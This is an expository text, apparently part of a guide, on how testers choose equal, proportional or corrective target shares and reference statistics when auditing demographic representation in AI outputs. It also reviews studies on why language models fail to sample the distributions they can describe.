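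Steel and colleagues report, from work by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that a scientific community may do better if some of its members pursue a theory other than the most promising one, because the other theory may turn out to be right. This is a good reason for a model to spread its suggestions evenly when someone asks for ten ways to solve a problem, but it doesn't justify balancing a hundred portraits of nurses, because the nurses in them aren't solving a problem together.

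Critics object that equal shares misinform. If half of the firefighters in a set of pictures are women, a viewer may conclude that women have no trouble entering the job. The shares also depend on how the tester divides people into groups.

Defenders can reply that a portrait of an invented firefighter is not a labour statistic, and that anyone who wants the statistic can ask for it. But Kay and colleagues found that viewers do draw conclusions from what they see, which weakens this reply. Defenders have a better reply for gender. Steel and colleagues point out that the egalitarian and representative concepts coincide when two categories are equally common in the reference population. An even split of women and men among firefighters matches adults in general, so defenders can present it as a picture of who could do the job. This reply doesn't extend to most other attributes. With the seven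 religious categories that Steel and colleagues use in one example, equal shares would give each category 14 per cent of all pictures of people, but hardly any country's population is divided that evenly.

### The case for proportional shares

A proportional target makes sense only if the answer is about some population and that population's present make-up is acceptable to reproduce. Its advocates can argue that it is accurate, gives named people equal chances and lets outsiders check the figures. It is also hard to meet. Smith and colleagues cite an audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 per cent of American workforce statistics.

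Proportional shares work especially well when one view is more common because the evidence favours it. Steel and colleagues mention that journalists have been criticised for giving climate scientists and climate sceptics equal attention. An answer that represents climate scientists' views in proportion avoids this fault, but one that represents the general public's views in proportion may not, so the argument for proportional shares holds only when the population is suitable.

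Where injustice explains the unequal shares, the argument reverses. A panel with one woman among its ten members may match the profession's share of women exactly and still look like what Steel and colleagues call "abject tokenism". *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) develops this into a general case against using accuracy to judge how AI models depict people, and raises three objections.

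Their most important objection is that an accurate depiction can help keep an unjust arrangement in place. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. Engelmann and Susser call the results "more or less accurate", but argue that they reinforce associations that keep women's status low. They also ask who has the authority to decide what represents a group accurately. Developers can consult members of the group, but they usually choose whom to consult and whether to act on the advice. Many groups also have no fixed make-up or agreed set of customs that a depiction could match, so recording one version of a culture in a dataset favors some members' view of it over others'.

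Engelmann and Susser would judge depictions by recognition instead, a term from political philosophy for treating people as having equal standing. They rely on Nancy Fraser's principle of "parity of participation", under which a just society lets all adults deal with one another as peers. On this view, a picture wrongs a group if it helps to lower the group's standing relative to others, even if it is accurate. The same test applies within a group, so a religious minority can't demand recognition for practices that subordinate its own women. Inaccuracy is still a useful warning sign, but correcting it doesn't guarantee justice.

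Defenders of proportional shares can reply that the example of the doctors doesn't separate the harm of accurate shares from the harm of exaggerated ones. "Mostly men" could describe 60 per cent or 95 per cent, and Kay and colleagues found that image searches exaggerated stereotypes. Some of the harm may therefore come from exaggeration, which a proportional target would remove. Defenders can also reply that the objections about authority and shifting identities are strong when a model's output is presented as a "traditional" wedding or as the voice of a culture, but weaker when the target is a count of women among registered nurses, although someone still has to choose the country and year.

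Recognition also doesn't determine a specific share. Fraser insists that no metric or algorithm can calculate parity of participation, and Engelmann and Susser agree that people have to settle it by public argument. They grant that there are reasonable arguments against deliberately inaccurate results, and that such results could reduce users' trust in a model. Their argument shows that accuracy alone can't settle which shares to choose, but it doesn't show that equal or corrective shares would raise anybody's standing. That is partly an empirical question, and the experiments on viewers haven't answered it.

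### The case for corrective shares

A corrective target presupposes that some groups have suffered exclusion or stereotyping, and that a model's answers are an appropriate place to address this. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) relate the idea to arguments for affirmative action, including that it compensates for past and present exclusion and that it serves the common good without doing an injustice to anyone. The second argument fits invented people especially well, because showing more women among imaginary engineers takes nothing from any real man. Richter and colleagues also quote earlier research suggesting that temporary over-representation might draw attention to discrimination.

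Deliberation gives a further reason to raise a small group's share. Steel and colleagues argue that a strictly proportional panel can drown out minority views, and that people whom an institution has marginalised may know things about it that others don't. The argument applies to requests for opinions, sources or experts, but not to portraits, for the same reason as before.

The main objection to a corrective target is that it has no natural size or end date. Any share of women above 10 per cent would be corrective for the 1,000 physicists, and history doesn't determine whether the right figure is 15 or 60 per cent. The usual answer is to choose the number through an open process and to fix it, along with a review date, before the test. The organisers in British Columbia did something like this with their minimum of two places. This makes a corrective target testable, but two careful groups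 could still choose different numbers.

The direction of the correction also depends on what the picture shows. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of people with dark skin. A rule that always raised the share of marginalised groups would make this worse. For unflattering roles, a corrective target has to lower the share of the stereotyped group, so the tester must judge whether each role is flattering, which isn't necessary with a uniform or proportional target. Context can also rule out correction, as it did for Gemini's images of German soldiers.

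### What users choose

Richter and colleagues asked users directly in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 719 people in the United States who matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first answered 15 questions of the form "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six covered the categories under study: chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. ("Kindergartner" evidently meant a teacher, since participants guessed that four in five were women.) The other nine were meant to disguise the study's purpose.

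Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images for one of the six categories. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women rose from zero to ten for half of the participants and fell from ten to zero for the rest. Participants indicated which mix they found appropriate. About 120 people judged each category.

On average, participants wanted a mix close to the one they believed existed. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the difference was not statistically significant. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, participants wanted a more even mix than they believed existed, but still well short of equal. Women and men gave similar answers, as did participants with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

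Individual answers varied much more than the averages suggest. In 26 per cent of responses, the chosen split exactly matched the participant's belief about the real one. In 5 per cent, the participant chose an equal split despite believing the real one was unequal, and in 12 per cent, the participant put the less common gender in the majority. In another 14 per cent, the participant wanted only the dominant gender despite knowing that the other existed, apparently preferring typical examples to a cross-section. The table gives the percentage of responses in each category.

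| Category | Same as believed | Equal split | Less common gender in the majority | More even than believed, but not equal | More lopsided than believed | Left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 18 | 5 | 16 | 43 | 12 | 6 |
| Firefighter | 32 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 37 | 3 |
| Nurse | 26 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 18 | 6 |
| Kindergartner | 30 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 33 | 5 |
| Terrorist | 24 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 32 | 4 |
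| Thief | 26 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 31 | 13 |

The last column covers people who thought the real split was equal or who named the wrong gender as dominant. The 14 per cent who wanted only the dominant gender are counted in the "more lopsided" column.

Richter and colleagues treat the 26 per cent as a minimum. Participants answered in steps of one person in ten, and about two-thirds of those in the "more even" and "more lopsided" columns were only one step away from their stated belief. After 15 questions, some had probably forgotten what they had said.

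Forgetting can't explain the answers about chief executives, though, because it should produce errors in both directions. In 43 per cent of those answers, the split people wanted was more even than the one they believed existed, and in only 12 per cent was it more lopsided. With those who chose an equal split or a female majority included, 64 per cent wanted more women among chief executives than they thought there were, compared with 28 per cent for firefighters. Equal shares had little support for any occupation. The conclusion that users prefer "statistical alignment" fairly summarises the averages, but it does not describe what most people wanted for chief executives.

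The alignment was also with participants' beliefs rather than actual statistics. Participants thought that 24 per cent of nurses were men, nearly twice the 13 per cent in the American labour figures. They thought that 20 per cent of chief executives were women, but Richter and colleagues put the figure at about 10 per cent for the 500 largest American companies. A model that matched these beliefs would therefore fail a proportional test, overstating the share of male nurses by 11 percentage points. Pictures can also shift beliefs about real shares, so a target based on users' beliefs might partly reproduce the pictures they had already seen. Richter and colleagues suggest studying this feedback in later research.

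The experiment covered one attribute in one country and used images of ten people, so it is weaker evidence about what users want when they ask for a single portrait. People's preferences also can't settle which target is right. People may prefer a stereotype because it is familiar, which would fit the high ratings that Kay and colleagues found for stereotyped results. Richter and colleagues accept that designers may put an ideal ahead of what users want, but ask them to state that value judgement openly. Testers should do the same when they choose a target.

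In many tests, the choice of target won't change the verdict. If a model draws 100 nurses and all are women, it has drawn too few men whether the target is the workforce share (13 men), the share Americans believe there are (24), the share they find appropriate (about a third) or an equal split (50). But if it draws 30 men, that is more than twice the workforce share and still 20 short of an equal split, so a tester who hasn't chosen a target can't say whether the model should draw more men or fewer.

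## Setting the categories and the reference figures

A tester who has chosen equal, proportional or corrective shares still needs to work out the target numbers. Equal shares require a list of categories. Proportional shares also require a population to match, and corrective shares usually start from one. Two testers who want the same kind of target can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same hundred pictures if they use different categories or populations.

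### Equal shares depend on the list of categories

Suppose a tester wants equal shares by race and uses two categories, White and Asian. Half of the pictures should show Asian people. If the tester divides Asian people into South Asian and East Asian, each of the three categories gets a third, so two thirds of the pictures should show Asian people. In general, with equal shares over k categories, splitting one category into m parts raises its combined share from 1/k to m/(k + m − 1).

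A batch of 50 White, 25 South Asian and 25 East Asian people meets the uniform target if the categories are White and Asian. If South Asian and East Asian are separate categories, the batch's total variation distance from the uniform target is 0.17. No batch can meet both targets, because White people would have to make up half of it under the first and a third under the second.

Proportional targets stay consistent however the tester divides people. If a population is 80 per cent White, 12 per cent South Asian and 8 per cent East Asian, the target for Asian people totals 20 per cent whether the tester uses one Asian category or two. Using two does make the test stricter, because a batch of 80 White and 20 South Asian people would pass with a single Asian category but fail with separate ones.

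Anyone who sets a uniform target therefore has to defend the list of categories as well as the choice of equal shares. This is hardest for race. People disagree about whether South Asians are a separate group, and the answer varies with place and purpose. Official figures also tend to record how people identify themselves, while a picture shows only how someone looks. A corrective target has a related weakness, since a model could meet a higher target for Asian people by adding only East Asians.

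### Recovering a group from a blurred picture

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, study the problem mathematically for software that turns a blurred picture into a sharp one. One such program, PULSE, had turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. The original picture is x\*, the blurred version is y and the reconstruction is x̂. The software receives only y, which many different originals could have produced, so it has to fill in the missing details.

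Their main example is a set of pictures of which 80 per cent show dogs and 20 per cent show cats. The blurring is so heavy that even the most cat-like result is only twice as likely to arise from a cat picture as from a dog picture. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this most cat-like result came from a dog is

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

If 80 per cent of a set of pictures show dogs, the rest show cats, and all are too blurred to tell apart, software that maximises accuracy labels every picture a dog and gets every cat wrong. A language model at temperature 0 leaves out small groups for the same reason.

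Jalal and colleagues tested PULSE using an image model trained on 80 per cent dogs. They gave it 125 images of cats and 500 of dogs, each reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE reconstructed 101 of the cats as dogs but only 10 of the dogs as cats. When they reversed the proportions, it reconstructed 123 of 125 dogs as cats and one of 500 cats as a dog, so the cause was the size of the group rather than anything about cats.

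They define three standards for such software:

- Representation demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of coming out as itself. Pr(x̂ ∈ c | x\* ∈ c) must be equal for every group c.
- Proportional representation requires each group's share of the reconstructions to equal its share of the originals, so Pr(x̂ ∈ c) = Pr(x\* ∈ c).
- Conditional proportional representation requires the same match for each blurred picture separately, so Pr(x̂ ∈ c | y) = Pr(x\* ∈ c | y). If two-thirds of the originals behind a particular blur are dogs, the software should turn that blur into a dog two-thirds of the time.

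Parity here means equal recovery rates, not equal shares of the output. Software that perfectly restored 80 pictures of dogs and 20 of cats would satisfy parity, even though 80% of its output would be dogs.

Parity and proportional representation conflict when one group is a majority. Suppose the software correctly recovers a fraction α of the dogs and the same fraction of the cats. From 80 dogs and 20 cats, it produces

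80α + 20(1 − α)

dogs. This equals 80 only if α = 1. At a recovery rate of 0.9, for example, 8 dogs become cats and 2 cats become dogs, which leaves 74 dogs and 26 cats. With equal error rates, the majority always loses more members than it can gain. Jalal and colleagues prove that the conflict arises whenever one group makes up more than half of the originals and the software can't always tell it from the others. Without a majority, the exchanges can balance.

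Parity also depends on the list of categories, as a uniform target does. Suppose software reconstructs White, South Asian and East Asian people as members of their own group 80 per cent of the time, and reconstructs 10 per cent of each Asian group as the other. If the tester merges the two Asian groups, those mistakes no longer count, and the recovery rate for Asian people is 90 per cent. The rate for White people is still 80 per cent, so the software no longer satisfies parity. Only perfect reconstruction satisfies parity for every possible grouping.

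Conditional proportional representation can hold for every grouping at once, but only if the software uses posterior sampling, which means drawing a possible original at random according to how likely each one is given the blurred picture. If the standard holds for every grouping, then for any set of pictures, the output is as likely to fall in the set as the original is. Two probability distributions that agree on every set are the same, so the software must be drawing from the true probabilities.

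The words "every grouping" matter because a model can meet the standards for broad categories and fail them for narrower ones. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) describes software that produces varied cats but turns every blurred dog into the same dog. If the blurred pictures always reveal the species, this software satisfies all three standards for the categories "cat" and "dog", even though it is useless for dogs. It would fail if the dogs were divided by breed. Similarly, a model that draws nurses could include the correct share of men but make them all look alike.

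Posterior sampling also disadvantages small groups. On the same 125 cats and 500 dogs, it turned 70 cats (56 per cent) into dogs and 59 dogs (12 per cent) into cats. The output was 18 per cent cats, close to the true 20 per cent and far above the 5 per cent from PULSE. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that with two groups, the minority always has the higher error rate under this method. Treating the groups as equally common can restore parity, but this requires defining the groups in advance.

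### From blurred pictures to open-ended requests

A blurred picture and a written request each allow more than one output. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) treats both as conditions given to a generative model and lists the three standards as measures for such models in general. When the condition is a written request, conditional proportional representation sets a proportional target for each request separately, which is stricter than matching the overall total. Suppose one job is 75 per cent female and another is 25 per cent female. A model that draws only women for the first and only men for the second produces half women overall, which is the correct total, but gets the share of women wrong for both jobs.

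Recovery rates don't apply to open-ended requests, because someone who asks for "a nurse" has no original nurse for the model to recover. Parity would formally require equal shares in one case, where the blurred picture held no clue to the group, because each group's recovery rate would then be its share of the output. But this is a weak argument for a uniform target, because parity is meant to protect people whom the software might misrepresent, and an open-ended request involves no such person.

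The result about posterior sampling also leaves open which population is the right reference. Jalal and colleagues built their test sets to match the training data, so 20 per cent cats was the correct share by design. A model that sampled perfectly from pictures on the web would match those pictures under every grouping, but if they misrepresented the nursing workforce, its output would too. Jalal and colleagues also note that conditional proportional representation is hard to verify without knowing all the relevant probabilities.

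A tester with a proportional target should label answers in the finest categories that the reference figures support. The tester can merge categories later, because their proportional shares add up to the share of the broader category, but splitting a category would mean going back to the answers.

### Which population to match

The share of women among American doctors depends heavily on the population chosen. In 2025, women made up 39.2 per cent of active physicians in the United States, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). They made up 55 per cent of the students who entered medical school that year, according to Women in Academia Report's *The Gender Gap in U.S. Medical School Enrollments*.

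| Reference population | Women, per cent |
|---|---|
| Active physicians, United States | 39.2 |
| New medical students, United States | 55 |
| Active physicians, District of Columbia | 51.3 |
| Active physicians, Utah | 28.1 |
| Paediatricians, United States | 67.2 |
| Orthopaedic surgeons, United States | 7.0 |

Men should be the majority in a model's pictures of doctors if the reference group is current doctors, and women should be if it is new medical students. A model that draws 47 women in 100 pictures has drawn eight too many by the first standard and eight too few by the second.

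Current doctors are the natural reference for "a doctor", because the request is about doctors as they are. New entrants are a better reference for "a medical student" or for a leaflet that shows teenagers who is joining the profession. "A young doctor" falls in between. Women are now a slight majority of the residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) who attended American medical schools, according to ACGME, the body that accredits their training programmes (*Women's History Month*, 2026).

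However, the figure for new students is not a forecast of the future workforce, because it covers only schools that award the MD degree. Other American schools award a DO, which also leads to practice as a physician, and a quarter of active physicians (25.6 per cent) trained abroad. Someone who prefers the higher figure because it is "where medicine is heading" is making a prediction and should give evidence for it.

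The reference figure could also depend on the user's location. A model would then draw women in about 51 of every 100 pictures of doctors for users in the District of Columbia, and in about 28 for users in Utah. This makes sense if users want pictures of the doctors they might meet, but a user in Utah may be illustrating a national magazine. Small places also give strange targets, such as American Samoa, where the AAMC figure of 0 per cent would rule out women. And a model often has no information about where its user is.

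When a request gives no hint of place, using a world figure avoids favouring one country. But that figure doesn't describe any particular country, and it mostly reflects the countries with the most workers. When the request doesn't mention a job, as in "a person smiling", the whole population is a better reference than any workforce.

For some requests, the only available reference is how people would answer. No register lists the correct shares for "name a film" or "should voting be compulsory?", but a survey can measure how people reply. Such a reference also includes people's mistakes. The experiment by Richter and colleagues showed that a model that drew nurses to match Americans' beliefs would draw too many men.

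When a service picks from real people or things, a tester can instead compare its choices with the pool it picks from. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) discusses this for search results. National statistics may give the gender split for nurses, but nobody publishes it for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with three years' experience. In that case, the tester can use the average make-up of all the candidates the service considers relevant. The test then shows only whether the ranking reflects the service's own data. If a job site refuses to list female engineers, a ranking of the remaining men would pass, so Sapiezynski and colleagues want auditors to first check how the service builds its pool.

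Even a single service can have two possible reference figures. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran the same search on a dating service 672 times, with 100 profiles in each list, and used software to infer race from the photographs. Black people made up 13 per cent of the 4,407 different profiles, but 16 per cent of an average list. The lists clearly over-represented Black people relative to the set of different profiles, although most individual lists were fair relative to the average list. The service may have been showing Black profiles more often because they received fewer clicks, to make up for the difference. A tester who used the average list as the reference would miss the over-representation.

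### Missing, outdated and binary figures

Official statistics often lack the number a tester needs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in American occupations each year, but it leaves the shares blank for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers, such as air traffic controllers. Using the figure for a wider group instead is risky. Women held 21.5 per cent of jobs in transport and material moving in 2025, but they were 7.0 per cent of aircraft pilots and 74.1 per cent of flight attendants.

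A published zero needs care too. The same table puts women at 0.0 per cent of "brickmasons, blockmasons, and stonemasons", a group of 121,000 workers. This is an estimate from a household survey, so it doesn't show that there are no women in these jobs. A target of zero also makes the representation ratio impossible to calculate, because the target is the denominator.

Race figures may add up to more than 100 per cent because the categories overlap. For cooks, the table gives 71.4 per cent White, 17.3 per cent Black, 5.6 per cent Asian and 39.2 per cent Hispanic or Latino, a total of 133.5. The Bureau also counts Hispanic people in the race columns, because they may be of any race. A tester who wants separate categories needs to know how many Hispanic cooks are White, but the table doesn't give that figure. It also doesn't give the share of Black women, because it reports gender and race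 separately. The AAMC counts Hispanic physicians in a category of their own, so "White" has a different meaning in the two sources.

Some reference figures include people whose race is unknown. The AAMC reports that 55.8 per cent of active physicians are White and that it has no race or ethnicity data for 8.5 per cent. If the tester leaves out the unknown cases, the White share rises to 61 per cent. The true share could be anywhere from 55.8 to 64.3 per cent, depending on how many of the physicians with missing data are White. If the White share in a model's output falls inside that range, the model has not clearly missed the target.

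Gender figures usually have only two categories. The AAMC's data on physicians come from the American Medical Association, which records gender as "male" or "female", so they provide no target for non-binary doctors, which is different from a target of zero. Among new students, Women in Academia Report counts 12,900 women and 10,409 men, but the AAMC gives the class size as 23,440. The remaining 131 students, about 0.6 per cent, may have given another gender or no answer. A tester with binary figures can restrict the test to the ratio of women to men and state that it covers nothing else.

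An old reference figure can make the wrong group the expected majority. Women were about 48 per cent of new medical students in 2015, so a tester who used that figure today would expect a slight male majority, although women are now a clear majority. Women's share of all active physicians changes more slowly, because nearly a quarter of those physicians are 65 or older.

A figure can also change because the method did, even if the population didn't. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the AAMC has changed how it collects race and ethnicity data, which limits comparisons with earlier years. The Bureau's annual figures for 2025 leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, so they are not strictly comparable with other years. One missing month will rarely matter to a test of a model, but a new question about race might. A tester should record the source, year and definitions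 with the target, so that someone can later tell whether the model or the statistics changed.

### Letting users declare the target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting the user of an image model choose equal shares, shares based on statistics for a country or the world, or shares the user specifies. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, lists the relevant groups and supplies a share for each, with sources and a confidence score. The software then writes a version of the request for each group and generates pictures in those proportions.

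If the language model finds no statistics or has low confidence in them, the software falls back on equal shares, about 16.7 per cent each, for the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed. Users can set a different fallback.

Because the target is explicit, other people can examine and dispute it. Nizam and Davis don't claim that any target is correct, and they acknowledge that a user could declare one that excludes a group. In their tests, pictures shifted toward the declared target. The system can also aim between two standards, as in the setting that averages the statistics with equal shares.

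The main weakness is that the language model supplies the categories as well as the figures, and the number of categories determines what an equal share is. In an example for "doctor", it returns 55.2 per cent White, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent "Other". A user who asks for equal shares gets 25 per cent of each. If the model had listed Hispanic doctors separately, each group would have received 20 per cent.

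The "Other" category is a problem in itself. The example's figures are close to the AAMC's, in which 18.7 per cent of physicians are not recorded as White, Asian or Black. Nearly half of those are physicians whose race the AAMC doesn't know. If the language model used similar data, the software would be depicting a group that exists partly because of gaps in the records.

Nizam and Davis accept that the language model's figures may be wrong or biased, so they log the sources it cites and its confidence. But a confidence score from the same model is not an independent check. A tester who uses such a system should look up the cited source and confirm the number, the year and the population.

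The fallback to equal shares isn't neutral either. It applies to requests such as "a person suspected of a crime" and "someone struggling financially", although arrest and poverty statistics exist. Nizam and Davis reject those statistics as targets because the figures reflect policing patterns and other systemic factors. This is a reasonable moral judgement, but workforce figures also reflect discrimination, so a designer who uses them for doctors and rejects arrest figures for suspects should explain why.

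The categories in the target can also differ from those in the test. Nizam and Davis set targets for occupations by race, because labour statistics use race, but they measure skin tone, because it is visible in a picture. They note that the two don't correspond one to one. Measuring skin tone can therefore show whether the people in the pictures became darker-skinned or lighter-skinned, but not whether 19.7 per cent of the doctors are Asian.

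A declared target is most useful when one person wants a set of pictures for a known purpose. A user who types only "a doctor" into a general chatbot hasn't declared a target, so the company has to choose a default and the tester has to choose a standard for judging it.

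## Collecting answers from the model

A tester can measure how often a model gives each valid option by making the same request many times and counting the answers. Two quicker methods are to read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or to ask the model what the shares are. The three methods can give very different results for the same model. Only the count describes what users receive, because their answers are produced in the same way.

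### Three ways of obtaining a distribution

To count repeated answers, the tester sends the request in many separate conversations and sorts the results. This works for text and images and for answers of any length, but it takes many requests, and the shares vary by chance.

For a one-word answer, a single request for token probabilities is enough, because the software samples from these probabilities at temperature 1. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, read them for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on ten requests, including a coin flip and a die roll. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of about 99.9 per cent even when the request specified a fair coin.

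Longer answers such as "Marie Curie" are harder to handle because they take several tokens, and the companies reported probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step of the answer the model gave. The reported probabilities can also differ from how often the model gives an answer. For a plain die roll, DeepSeek answered 4 all five times, although those answers had an average probability of about 0.3. If the real chance of a 4 were 0.3, all five answers would be 4 less than 1% of the time.

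Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a model that reasons first may already have chosen its answer before it writes the final response. If it chose "she" in half of its conversations and "he" in the other half, each final answer would have a probability near 100 per cent, although the true shares are equal. Often the tester can't get the probabilities at all. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum quotes an error message according to which reasoning models don't support them, though GPT-5.1 returned some.

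A verbalised distribution also takes one request, such as "What percentage of people would choose each option?" *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models matched human data more closely when they stated the distribution than when they were sampled repeatedly. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tended to match it more closely when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

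### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They mainly tested GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 separate requests per test. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78 per cent of requests, and only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared. When the request ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent of requests.

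GPT-4o did not give answers in the requested shares when the prompt stated them. When told to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent, it answered A all 200 times, and when the percentages were swapped, it answered B all 200 times. When told to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1.

The next test gave GPT-4o five target distributions: equal shares for the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. When GPT-4o gave one answer per request, the mean total variation distance from the target was 0.52. None of seven changes to the prompt, such as showing GPT-4o its earlier results or 20 correct examples, brought the mean below 0.43. When it gave the percentages, or a list of 20 draws, in response to a single request, the mean was 0.03.

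One of the failed prompts told GPT-4o to make up a random number between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, to answer A if the number was below 0.7. The method is sound, but every number GPT-4o made up for this target lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Gu and colleagues found that models could follow such a procedure when the prompt supplied a truly random number. Given such a number, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for equal shares.

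The 0.03 overstates how well GPT-4o can describe a distribution, because the request already contained the target and the model had little to do but repeat it. Survey questions are a fairer test. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 invented people, with one request per person, and the distribution of its answers was on average 0.46 away from that of the real respondents. When they instead asked GPT-4o for the percentages, with one request per question, the distance was 0.22.

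Chance explains little of the 0.46 distance, since 100 random draws from the real answers would differ from them by at most about 0.08 on average. A poor choice of invented people did not cause it either, because profiles copied from the actual respondents gave 0.48. The distance was large because the model repeated itself. When Jang and colleagues asked the same invented person the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57 of 100 cases. The description was better but still not good, since a distance of 0.22 means that 22 per cent of the answers are in the wrong category.

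Jang and colleagues repeated the tests with random numbers and the five targets on other models. The last two columns of the table are averages over the five targets.

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of answers | Distance, one answer per request | Distance, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
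| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 spread its random numbers much more widely than the others, but it still missed the five targets by much more than chance would explain. Gu and colleagues found similar failures in Gemini models up to version 3.5. In 1,024 separate requests, they told each model to pick one of four servers to inspect, giving each server an equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that they picked only about once in 1,000 requests.

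*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 text requests and 100 requests about an image, each asking for a random choice between equivalent options. It repeated each request 50 times at temperature 1 with reasoning switched off. On the English text requests, normalised entropy, which is 1 for equal shares, ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5, with GPT 5.1 at 0.60.

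Most of these experiments used prompts that explicitly requested a random choice, which few users do. The results are still relevant to a request for a nurse or a physicist, because a model that can't produce specified shares when asked is unlikely to produce the right ones when the prompt doesn't mention them.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't repair the shares

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, but this doesn't solve the problem when the gap between the options is large. For the 70/30 request, Jang and colleagues found that the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B.

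Sampling at temperature T divides that difference, 14.75, by T. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17 (14.75/0.85). The highest setting OpenAI allowed was 2, which reduces the difference to 7.4 and produces B about once in 1,600 answers.

A temperature of 17 would also turn nearly every answer into gibberish. At temperature 1, a nonsensical token whose log-probability is 30 below that of the best token appears about once in ten trillion draws. At temperature 17, it would be about 17 per cent as likely as the best token, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10, but the shares were still wrong, and the models increasingly failed to answer in the required form.

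No single temperature would suit every request. The three-way target in Jang and colleagues' study would have needed a temperature of about 7, and a target with five uneven shares would have needed more than 55. Temperature also can't change which option is the most likely. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave heads a probability of 68 per cent. Raising the temperature moves that probability towards 50 per cent and lowering the temperature moves it towards 100 per cent, so no setting gets it near 0.5 per cent. The model's underlying probabilities have to change, and Arabi and colleagues change them with further training.

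### Mode collapse and post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This often starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

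Jang and colleagues measured sampling after each training stage of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every intermediate version. The mean distance from the five targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of similar size also did worse than their base models.

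More training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code had a mean distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the assistant. Jang and colleagues had given base models a prompt with three worked examples, which could have explained part of the difference, so they ran another test with the same prompt for all versions. They added varying amounts of the changes that post-training had made to Qwen2.5's weights. The distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and reached 0.52 when they increased the changes by a quarter.

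This is good evidence that post-training makes sampling worse in small models. It doesn't show which stage is responsible, because each stage builds on the last and base models also missed the targets. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that how much variety each stage removes depends on the training data. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks, for versions of Olmo 3. The reasoning version lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, where its examples came from only two other models. The ordinary assistant version, with examples from more sources, lost 38 per cent at that stage and another 23 per cent in preference training. The two versions ended up with similar amounts of the original variety, 38 and 34 per cent. Switching off the visible reasoning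 did not restore the lost variety.

Some of this loss is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives a smaller variety of wrong answers. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for only 38 per cent of the lost variety on one set of programming tasks, but 83 per cent on a set of tasks with strict formatting instructions.

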